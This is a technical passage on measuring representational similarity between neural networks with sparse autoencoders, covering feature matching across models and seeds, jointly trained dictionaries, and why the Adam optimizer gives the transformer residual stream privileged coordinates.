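Both theories depend on how different the mixing matrices are. The rotation tests described earlier suggest that convolutional networks share some of their axes, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might converge on similar arrangements of superposed features. In that case, similarity scores would fall less than they would under random mixing.

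### Matching before and after an SAE

Longon and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks with known features. They generated about 10 million stimuli from 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to reconstruct them. For each size, they compared two networks with different random starting weights. The weights show directly how a network arranges its features. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5 over the features that both represented, so separate training runs can arrange the same features differently.

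They then trained a TopK SAE with 64 entries on each network and computed the soft matching score again, using SAE features in place of neurons:

| Neurons | Features shared by the two networks | Soft matching score after the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Few | Lower |
| 16 | More | Much higher |
| 32 | Nearly all 64 | Much higher, approaching 1 |

With 64 features, about 6.4 of them active at a time, $k \ln(F/k)$ is about 15, so 32 neurons are more than enough. Semi-matching also gave higher correlations between SAE features and true features than between neurons and true features. This is good evidence that the SAEs recovered the true features, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two networks. Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell for the 8-neuron networks because they shared few features. If so, an SAE doesn't simply make any two networks look alike.

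For trained image models (ResNet50 and a vision transformer, each trained on ImageNet from different starting weights), the soft matching score also tended to rise after the SAE. The rise was clearer in deeper layers, while in intermediate layers, particularly of ResNet50, the SAE could lower the score. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and sparser features, which favors superposition, while features in intermediate layers may already be separate enough that the SAE mainly adds errors. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the check used on the toy models is not possible here.

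### Regression and brain activity

Linear regression is more flexible than matching, but superposition affects it too, as the 72% in the three-feature example shows. In the sparse version of that example, the recovered features would predict B's neurons perfectly, since B's neurons are weighted sums of them. Only the source network needs an SAE, because the regression can recombine the features to fit the target.

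Longon and colleagues found that SAE features generally predicted another network's neurons better than the original neurons did, in both toy and image models. The researchers also used the penultimate layers of two pretrained models to predict fMRI responses in the higher ventral stream. For one participant, using SAE features increased the score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three participants showed very similar patterns. The SAE was trained without any brain data, so it can't have learned to fit the fMRI responses.

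When both networks had SAEs, however, regression between SAE features scored consistently lower than regression between neurons, except for the 32-neuron toy networks. If two SAEs recover the same features, each set should predict the other almost perfectly. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant entries in the larger dictionaries. Sparse values may also be harder to predict than neurons. Whatever the reason, a higher soft matching score for the image models doesn't mean that their SAEs found the same set of features. The score can rise from a low starting point because individual units have become easier to pair, even while each network as a whole becomes harder to predict from the other.

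Liu and colleagues compared pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. For most pairs, one layer's SAE features predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. However, they trained the two SAEs together, using a loss that partly measured how well each layer's SAE features reconstructed the other layer, so the SAEs were trained to make the same prediction that the test measured. An encoder and a decoder trained this way form a small nonlinear network, which could beat linear regression whenever two layers have a nonlinear relationship, with or without superposition. Liu and colleagues tested on held-out images, which rules out overfitting but not this explanation. Their simulations with independently trained SAEs are more convincing. When the data met the conditions for recovery, these SAEs restored most of the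 lost similarity, although they also had the correct number of features and sparsity.

### Recovered features, sparsity or more candidates

Besides separating features, an SAE gives each network a larger pool of units to match and sets most of their activations to zero. Either change could raise a similarity score.

A larger pool of candidate directions can produce a high similarity score even when one network's representation is a rotation of the other's. In the 45-degree example, neither network has any superposition, and the matched correlation between their neurons is 0.71. If we replace each network's two neurons with 100 directions spaced evenly around a circle, every direction in one network is within 1.8 degrees of a direction in the other. The matched correlation is then above 0.999, although neither set of directions singles out color or shape. The effect is weaker in high dimensions.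 For a whitened layer of 512 neurons, going from 512 candidates to 16,384 raises the upper estimate of the best chance correlation only from 0.16 to 0.19. The effect can be stronger in trained layers, because their effective dimension is often much lower than their number of neurons.

Sparsity makes correlations depend on very few stimuli. If two SAE features are each active on two images out of 1,000 and share one of those images, their correlation is about 0.5. Longon and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring pairs on held-out stimuli and by deleting every SAE feature that is inactive throughout any one part of the data. But the deletion limits the score to the more common features, which SAEs also find most easily.

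They also compared a randomly initialized SAE on one network with a trained SAE on the other. This controls for dictionary size and sparsity, but it's a lenient test. Two trained SAEs could agree with each other better than with a random one just because both follow the directions in which activations vary most. A stricter test would apply the same treatment to both networks:

| Control | What it tests |
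|---|---|
| SAEs with random, frozen encoders or decoders on both networks | Whether the gain requires learned features |
| SAEs trained on artificial Gaussian activations with the same covariances as the real ones | Whether the gain requires sparse structure in the data |
| SAEs trained on two untrained networks | Whether the gain requires features that the networks learned |
| A nonlinear predictor of similar size without sparsity | Whether a gain in regression comes from nonlinearity alone |
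| Toy networks with known overlap between their features | Whether the score follows the share of common features |

Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen SAEs on a language model nearly matched fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in how well single entries identified known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), which makes them a demanding baseline. When two networks are compared for similarity, the frozen weights should be drawn at random separately for each network, because sharing them could itself create agreement.

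The Gaussian control is meant to distinguish the two versions of the three-feature example. We would draw activations for both networks from a joint Gaussian with the same covariances as the real data, both within each network and between them. CKA, the linear regression score and the matched correlation between neurons would then be the same as for the real data, but there would be no sparse features to recover. If applying SAEs raised the soft matching score as much for these activations as for the real ones, the increase would not be evidence of superposition.

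Untrained networks are worth testing because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models. A gain in similarity between untrained networks could still reflect real features, but only features of the input that random weights preserve, such as individual words.

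The nonlinear predictor matters most for the brain results. Ordinary linear regression can already use any weighted sum of a layer's neurons, so a linear encoder could improve on it only through regularization. The gains of 13.9% and 3.5% therefore probably depend on the SAE's nonlinearity. This is compatible with superposition, since exact sparse recovery is also nonlinear, but other nonlinear functions of the same neurons might predict the voxels equally well.

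Toy networks with known feature overlap would show whether SAE scores can be compared across pairs of networks. Overlap and compression change together across Longon and colleagues' three sizes. Varying them separately, as Liu and colleagues did for raw activations, would show whether two heavily compressed networks with identical features get a higher SAE score than two lightly compressed networks that share only 70% of their features.

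## Matching sparse autoencoder features between models

Once we have an SAE for each of two networks, we can compare the networks feature by feature instead of neuron by neuron. This can undo some of the mixing that superposition causes, but the two SAEs don't list their features in the same order, so we still have to match them.

### Renumbering and rotating a dictionary

For activations $x$, an SAE computes

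$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ holds the features' activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. A layer with 768 dimensions might have an SAE with 24,576 features. The directions then act like a basis with 32 axes for every dimension, so most of them can't be perpendicular to one another.

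Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that we can shuffle the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ in the same way without changing the function or the features. With ReLU we could also rescale each feature, but training usually prevents this by keeping the decoder directions at unit length. We cannot rotate $f$, even though the decoder could undo the rotation, because the encoder's nonlinearity acts on each feature separately and a rotated $f$ would generally be neither sparse nor nonnegative. We can therefore reorder a dictionary's features but not mix them, as with the neurons in a ReLU layer.

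An SAE's feature activations can stay the same when the layer underneath it is rotated. If we replace $x$ with $Qx$, an SAE with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$ and decoder $QW_{\text{dec}}$ produces exactly the same $f$, and its feature directions rotate with the layer. Two networks that differ only by a rotation can therefore have SAE features with identical activations even if they share no neurons.

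### Pairing by activations or by directions

One way to pair features is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations. If each token is treated as a stimulus, a feature's activations across tokens are its tuning curve, so all the rules for matching neurons also apply to features. The models can have different widths and architectures, but comparing them token by token is simplest when they tokenize text the same way.

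Correlations take a lot of computation and data. Comparing every feature in a 12-layer model with every feature in a 24-layer model, at 24,576 features per layer, involves about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. Correlations for rare features are unreliable in small samples, because a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 is active only about three times in 30,000 tokens, compared with 100 times in a million.

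The alternative is to compare the features' directions, usually by cosine similarity. This needs only the weights, but it assumes that both SAEs describe the same space in the same coordinates. That is true for two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, but for neighboring layers it is an assumption about the residual stream. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov start from the hypothesis that most features persist from layer to layer with the same direction, and use the SAEs' weights to find the permutation.

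Paulo and Belrose question the evidence for this. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, the collection used in that work, were initialized with the same random seed. Features in neighboring layers might therefore match partly because their SAEs had the same starting weights.

Comparing feature directions between separately trained models usually makes no sense. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160m has 768, so we can't take the dot product of a direction in one with a direction in the other. Even when the widths are equal, the same feature can point in unrelated directions in the two models, so we first have to find a rotation that lines them up.

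### Best-partner and one-to-one pairing

Best-partner pairing matches each feature with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary, as in the semi-matching score described earlier. It overstates similarity when several features have the same partner. This happens easily with SAEs, because a larger dictionary often splits a general feature into several specific ones. If one SAE has a single feature for months and the other has a feature for each month, all twelve may be matched with the general feature. Best-partner scores also tend to rise with the number of candidates.

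One-to-one pairing overstates the difference between models because a feature with no counterpart, like the sixth face filter, still gets a partner. If one dictionary is larger, some of its features have no partner.

A cutoff removes most of the forced pairs. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, Paulo and Belrose found that both methods matched almost the same share of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two methods matched, where 1 would mean identical sets. These comparisons used dictionaries of equal size from the same model. The choice of method is likely to matter more when the dictionaries differ in size or when one model lacks many of the other's features.

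The cutoff also affects what counts as the same feature. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has an expected cosine of at most about 0.16 with it, so a match at 0.7 is unlikely to be chance. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If one SAE has two perpendicular features and another merges them into one halfway between them, the merged feature has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Best-partner pairing would count both specific features as shared, while one-to-one pairing would count only one.

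### A Transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether individual features recur across architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token, and has no attention heads. Both models learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer.

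They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer and recorded the features' activations on one million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer. Two further comparisons show how much of the difference has nothing to do with architecture:

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
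| Pythia trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with SAEs trained from a different seed | 0.81 |

The average score for Mamba is 0.26 below perfect, but changing only the SAE's seed accounts for 0.19 of that gap. Retraining Pythia accounts for another 0.05, and the change of architecture for only 0.02. This last figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features to match.

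More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba. Matching Mamba's features to Pythia's instead gave somewhat higher correlations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple, low-level features.

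The average correlations are limited evidence of universality because the features with correlations close to 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive the same tokens as input, so they might share these features even if they process text differently. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognizable meaning.

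MLP neurons in Pythia and comparable units in Mamba showed almost no similarity under the same test. This supports using SAEs, but the comparison is confounded because SAEs also have more candidate features and sparser activations. SAEs trained on an untrained Mamba model would be a better baseline, since they would show how many matches come from the text alone.

Wang and colleagues also studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After reading "A B" and later "A" again, a model with this ability predicts "B". They replaced Mamba's internal state, one layer at a time, with its state from a text in which "B" was a different token. This lowered the score for "B" by roughly 8 to 10 points at layer 17 but had little effect at most other layers. Like a transformer, Mamba first stores information about a token together with the token before it, then retrieves it when the earlier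 token reappears. But Mamba stores this information one token later than a transformer does, at the position after "B". This is evidence that the models share an algorithm, which feature correlations can't show, but it covers only one well-known algorithm.

### Similar arrangements of features

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether the directions of SAE features have similar spatial relations in two models, even if the SAEs learn different individual features. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" might be close together in both models.

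Their procedure was:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each feature with its most correlated counterpart.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five top tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features chose the same partner.
3. Put the remaining decoder directions into two matrices with one row per pair.
4. Compare the matrices with similarity measures that ignore rotation.
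5. Repeat the comparison with randomly re-paired features.

The rows of these matrices are features, not stimuli. Lan and colleagues used two measures. SVCCA reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features. These are some of the results:

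| Models and layers | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA | RSA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version (layer 12) | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

The similarity was highest between middle layers. Groups of features about one topic also matched, though not all of them did. For 24 emotion features in the two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. For 21 country features in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score of 0.39 was not significantly above the random score of 0.17.

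The random baseline shows that the pairing carries information, but this baseline is easy to beat. If features about months are close together in both models, and so are features about code, a pairing that only gets the topics right will score much higher than a random one. SVCCA scores are unaffected by stretching as well as rotation, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the distances between features are similar. RSA compares these distances directly, and its score of 0.195 is low. In high dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular and their distances differ only slightly, which may partly explain the low score.

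The scores also describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and they report that removing "non-concept" pairs raised the scores considerably. When they compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, they kept 7% and got an SVCCA score of 0.3. A more representative summary would give the share of features kept next to every score.

Two models can have similar features that are arranged differently. In the three-feature networks from the discussion of superposition, with one feature active at a time, a perfect SAE would recover the same three features from both networks, so the correlations that Wang and colleagues use would all be 1. But the first and second features are perpendicular in network A and 45 degrees apart in network B, while the second and third are 45 degrees apart in A and perpendicular in B. The distances between features in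 A would have a correlation of −0.5 with those in B. Lan and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in real models, where a set of feature pairs could have an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of 0.03.

### SAEs trained on the same model

All these scores depend on how reliably separate SAE training runs find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

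Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of an SAE's features did not appear in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 58% chance of being missing from each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features must appear in almost every SAE, while others rarely appear in more than one. The unmatched features aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that description as accurate.

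Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. They compared only decoder directions, matching each feature to the most similar one in each of the other SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features were either in nearly all of them (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often.

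The directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed but tended to lie in a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often learn different bases for the same region. This is the arbitrary basis hypothesis applied to only one part of the dictionary.

However, the subspace is large: its effective dimension is roughly 60% of the layer's. Two random subspaces of that size would each capture about 60% of the variance in the other, so some overlap is automatic. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that was trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE and worked almost as well in another.

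#### Can better training remove the disagreement?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between SAEs is largely achievable and that researchers should treat it as a basic test of an SAE. If the spark condition and the other requirements for unique recovery hold, two SAEs with perfect reconstruction must have the same dictionary, except for the order and scale of its features. They measure consistency by the average absolute cosine similarity after matching features one-to-one, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations.

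On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. Even random directions score fairly high in so few dimensions. The best of 16 random directions has an expected absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given feature, and I estimate that matching two random dictionaries one to one would give about 0.6. The standard SAEs may therefore have recovered very little. The TopK result is convincing for data that meet the theory's assumptions.

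Many feature pairs could still match poorly when the average cosine on real activations is 0.80. For example, 60% of the pairs could have a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.53. Results also conflict on which design is more consistent, since Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs had more overlap between seeds than TopK SAEs.

More data helps too, though slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. These are their results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

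| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its features stabilize. Agreement on a feature's partner is also weak evidence of a shared feature. In one weakly aligned pair, a feature for the word "average" had a partner that responded to mathematical formatting.

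Even these numbers may overstate how well features match across different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 features, that would almost never happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

### Cross-model scores and the within-model ceiling

If two models had exactly the same features, the expected score between them would still be no better than the score between two SAEs on one model. A cross-model result of 40% could mean that most features differ, or that the models are as similar as this method can detect. We need the within-model score to tell these apart, and it varies enormously with the method:

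| Study | Model and SAE | Measure | Two SAEs on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Average share matched by decoder | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 24,576 features per layer | Average best activation correlation | 0.81 |
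| Lan and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 32,768 features | SVCCA after filtering | 0.376 |
| Lan and colleagues | One-layer TinyStories model, 16,384 features | SVCCA after filtering | 0.94 |

Wang and colleagues' cross-architecture score of 0.74 is best compared with the 0.81 they also report, rather than with 1, and by that standard it looks much closer to full agreement. It is not comparable with the 42% for another Pythia-160M SAE, because the SAEs, the matching rule and the definition of a match all differ.

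The ceiling is less clear in Lan and colleagues' results because they give no score for two SAEs trained on the same Gemma model. Their SVCCA score between two different Gemma models is 0.70, much higher than the 0.376 between two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m. This can't mean that different Gemma models are more alike than Pythia-70m is to itself. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, which may have lowered their score.

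SAE quality also affects the share of usable pairs. On average, only 2% to 4% of pairs remained in comparisons with these briefly trained SAEs, while 20% to 30% usually remained in those with publicly available SAEs. In another control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy with random weights. About 1% of pairs remained, and their similarity scores were very low. The low scores are good evidence that the arrangement depends on what the model learned. But the 1% should be compared with the 2% to 4% for similar SAEs, rather than the 20% to 30% for publicly available ones.

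An unmatched feature is also hard to interpret, because it may be missing from the second model or only from the second model's SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside an SAE's reconstruction error. When comparing models, it would help to train several SAEs on each one and start with the stable features. The within-model baseline should then use the same selection, since dropping unstable features raises both the between-model score and the baseline.

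Gerasimov and colleagues have built dictionaries of stable features. They pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

### Training one dictionary on both models

Another option is to avoid matching by training a single dictionary on both models. Lan and colleagues mention two designs that do this, crosscoders, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, and universal SAEs, from Thasarathan and colleagues in 2025. Each dictionary entry has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. An entry counts as shared if both vectors are large, and seems to belong to only one model if the other model's vector is close to zero.

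The training objective can favor either outcome. Suppose the loss for models A and B is

$$\lVert x_A - \hat{x}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat{x}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big),$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are entry $i$'s decoder directions, $f_i$ is its activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Take a concept that both models represent with strength 1. One shared entry with activation $f$ has a penalty of $2\lambda f$, and two separate entries have the same total penalty. But the shared entry takes up only one place in the dictionary, so a limited dictionary size favors sharing. A TopK rule favors it further, because it counts one active entry instead of two.

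The same penalty can also hide features that the models do share. Suppose A represents a concept with strength 1 and B with strength $\beta$, and no other entry is active. For a fixed activation $f$, the loss is lowest when B's decoder direction has length

$$\max\Big(0,\; \beta - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $f = 1$, a concept with strength 0.1 in B gets a direction of length zero in B, while its direction in A keeps a length of 0.9. The entry then looks exclusive to A, although both models represent the concept.

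Universal SAEs are more strongly biased towards shared features. Their training encodes one model's activations and rewards codes that also reconstruct the activations of all the other models. A feature that only A has can't help when the activations come from B, and when they come from A, it improves only A's reconstruction. Finding mostly shared entries in such a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the models share most of their features. Liu and colleagues' jointly trained SAEs for DINO and CLIP had a similar problem.

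Joint training also doesn't establish whether two features are the same. A single dictionary entry could represent a fur detector in A and a dog-body detector in B with little error, because the two usually respond to the same photographs.

Two controls would help measure these biases. A joint dictionary trained on two rotated copies of one model should classify every entry as shared, and any exclusive entries would show how often the method misses a match. Pairing a trained model with an untrained one would show how many shared entries arise from the input alone. A separate test of whether the entries depend on the seed would require training the joint dictionary twice with different seeds and matching the entries of the two versions.

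## The transformer residual stream: special coordinates and rotated frames

Comparing decoder directions between two models assumes that both models use the same coordinates. SAEs on transformers are often trained on the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own, so the reason for treating a ReLU layer's neuron axes as special doesn't apply to it. Some of its coordinates still stand out within a single trained model. Separately trained models may not share these coordinates, and whether they do determines whether an SAE from one model can be used on the other.

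### Absorbing a rotation into the weights

Let $h$ be the stream's vector at one token. A layer reads it through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies some nonlinear function $g$, and adds the result back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h).$$

Now rotate $h$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, and replace the two weight matrices with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $QW_{\text{out}}$. The layer then produces

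$$Qh + QW_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q h) = Qh',$$

a rotated copy of its old result. If we also rotate the embedding (which writes the first vector) and the unembedding (which turns the last vector into scores for the next token), the model gives the same output for every text. The hidden neurons of the MLP blocks keep their activations too, because they come after $W_{\text{in}}$. Only the stream's coordinates change.

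Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace $Q$. But most transformers normalize the stream before passing it to each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so it allows rotations but not stretching. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but in a trained model we can merge the gains into the linear map that follows, $W_{\text{in}}$.

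LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. The vectors $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ have the same length, but subtracting the average turns the first into $(1.5, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ and the second into zero. LayerNorm therefore singles out only the direction along which all coordinates are equal, not a full set of axes. We can also move the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.

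*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry in large models. It rotates the residual stream of trained language models to make them easier to quantize. Quantization stores numbers in only a few bits, and one huge coordinate forces a scale so coarse that the others lose most of their detail. The rotation removes the huge coordinates without changing the model's output. With its numbers stored in 4 bits, the rotated Llama-2-70B kept 99% of its zero-shot performance (performance on tasks without worked examples).

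### The kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which shouldn't happen if the axes are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues asked why these large features lie along individual coordinates. A feature with a random direction in $d$ dimensions contributes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate, or about 1/36 in their own model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. Yet a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values beyond ±6, their threshold for an outlier.

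To avoid depending on a threshold, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector $x$ with average coordinate $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\big)^2}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction can be generated by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the resulting vector. If every feature has a random direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors. Its coordinates then also look like Gaussian draws, so their kurtosis should average 3, the value for a Gaussian, over many tokens.

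A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. If we take 1,280 Gaussian coordinates of typical size 1 and set one of them to 20, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 75. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, changing a typical one by about 0.56, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained model, where the kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

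The kurtosis test can provide evidence for a privileged basis but can't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues note that a stream could hold one feature per coordinate and still have a kurtosis of 3 if the features had Gaussian values.

High kurtosis is also weak evidence about tuning. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same coordinates have outliers whatever the text. An outlier that kept the same value for every token would raise the kurtosis without carrying any information about the input, and centering the tuning curves would remove it. A stream can therefore have outlier coordinates and still show no advantage for its original axes in a matched correlation.

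### Ruling out LayerNorm and number precision

Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm first because it is the only step in a standard transformer's forward pass that clearly depends on the coordinates. They trained a model using RMSNorm with a single gain for the whole vector, which makes the normalization independent of the coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

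The next possible explanation was limited numerical precision. Computers lose small differences when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained RMSNorm model barely changed its loss, while training from a different seed changed it much more.

Precision could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both models performed about as well as the original and had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

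In the first of these models, though, the heavy tails were as strong as in the original when the researchers looked at the activations after the rotation, in the coordinates the layers used for computation. In the model with separate rotations, the tails were small. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when many layers use the same ones. This suggested that the cause was the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion only provisionally, because they reached it by elimination and hadn't trained a model without Adam.

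### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) On the first step, $m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ is its absolute value, so every weight moves by about the same amount.

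Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$. Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. The step is again proportional to $(1, 1)$, but rotating it back gives $(1.41, 0)$. Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates used to store the weights, while plain gradient descent moves along $(3, 1)$ in both cases.

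*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) identifies which optimizers depend on the choice of basis. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo are rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not. Adam is still equivariant to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, because squaring the gradient entries commutes with reordering and removes the signs. Tanh commutes with these same transformations, so Adam treats the coordinates of the residual stream much as a tanh layer treats its neurons.

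Singh shows that an update that uses only the current gradient matrix $G$ is equivariant to rotations from the right if and only if it has the form $H(GG^\top)G$ for some matrix function $H$. This form is equivariant because replacing $G$ with $GQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, leaves $GG^\top$ unchanged, so the update becomes $H(GG^\top)GQ$.

To measure the effect in a transformer, Singh trained pairs of models that initially computed the same function but had different rotations inside their attention heads. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key weights, so applying the same rotation to both does not change the output. The two models kept computing the same function under gradient descent, apart from rounding errors, but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. These rotations act within attention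 heads instead of on the residual stream, but Adam depends on coordinates for the same reason in both cases.

Adam's axes can affect what a model learns, as well as where the model stores it. Singh compared optimizers on recovering a hidden low-rank matrix from too few measurements. With the best learning rate for each optimizer, every run with an equivariant optimizer had a lower error than every run with a non-equivariant one. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) found that a slight rotation of the data could move Adam's linear classifier further from the ideal boundary than gradient descent's. Choosing Adam's coordinates from the gradients, so that the coordinates rotate with the data, restored its advantage over gradient descent.

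### Training without Adam's axes

*S2D* (2026) cites a direct comparison of Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in a language model trained with Adam but stayed far lower with SGD. The model had only 12 million parameters, which made the comparison practical even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

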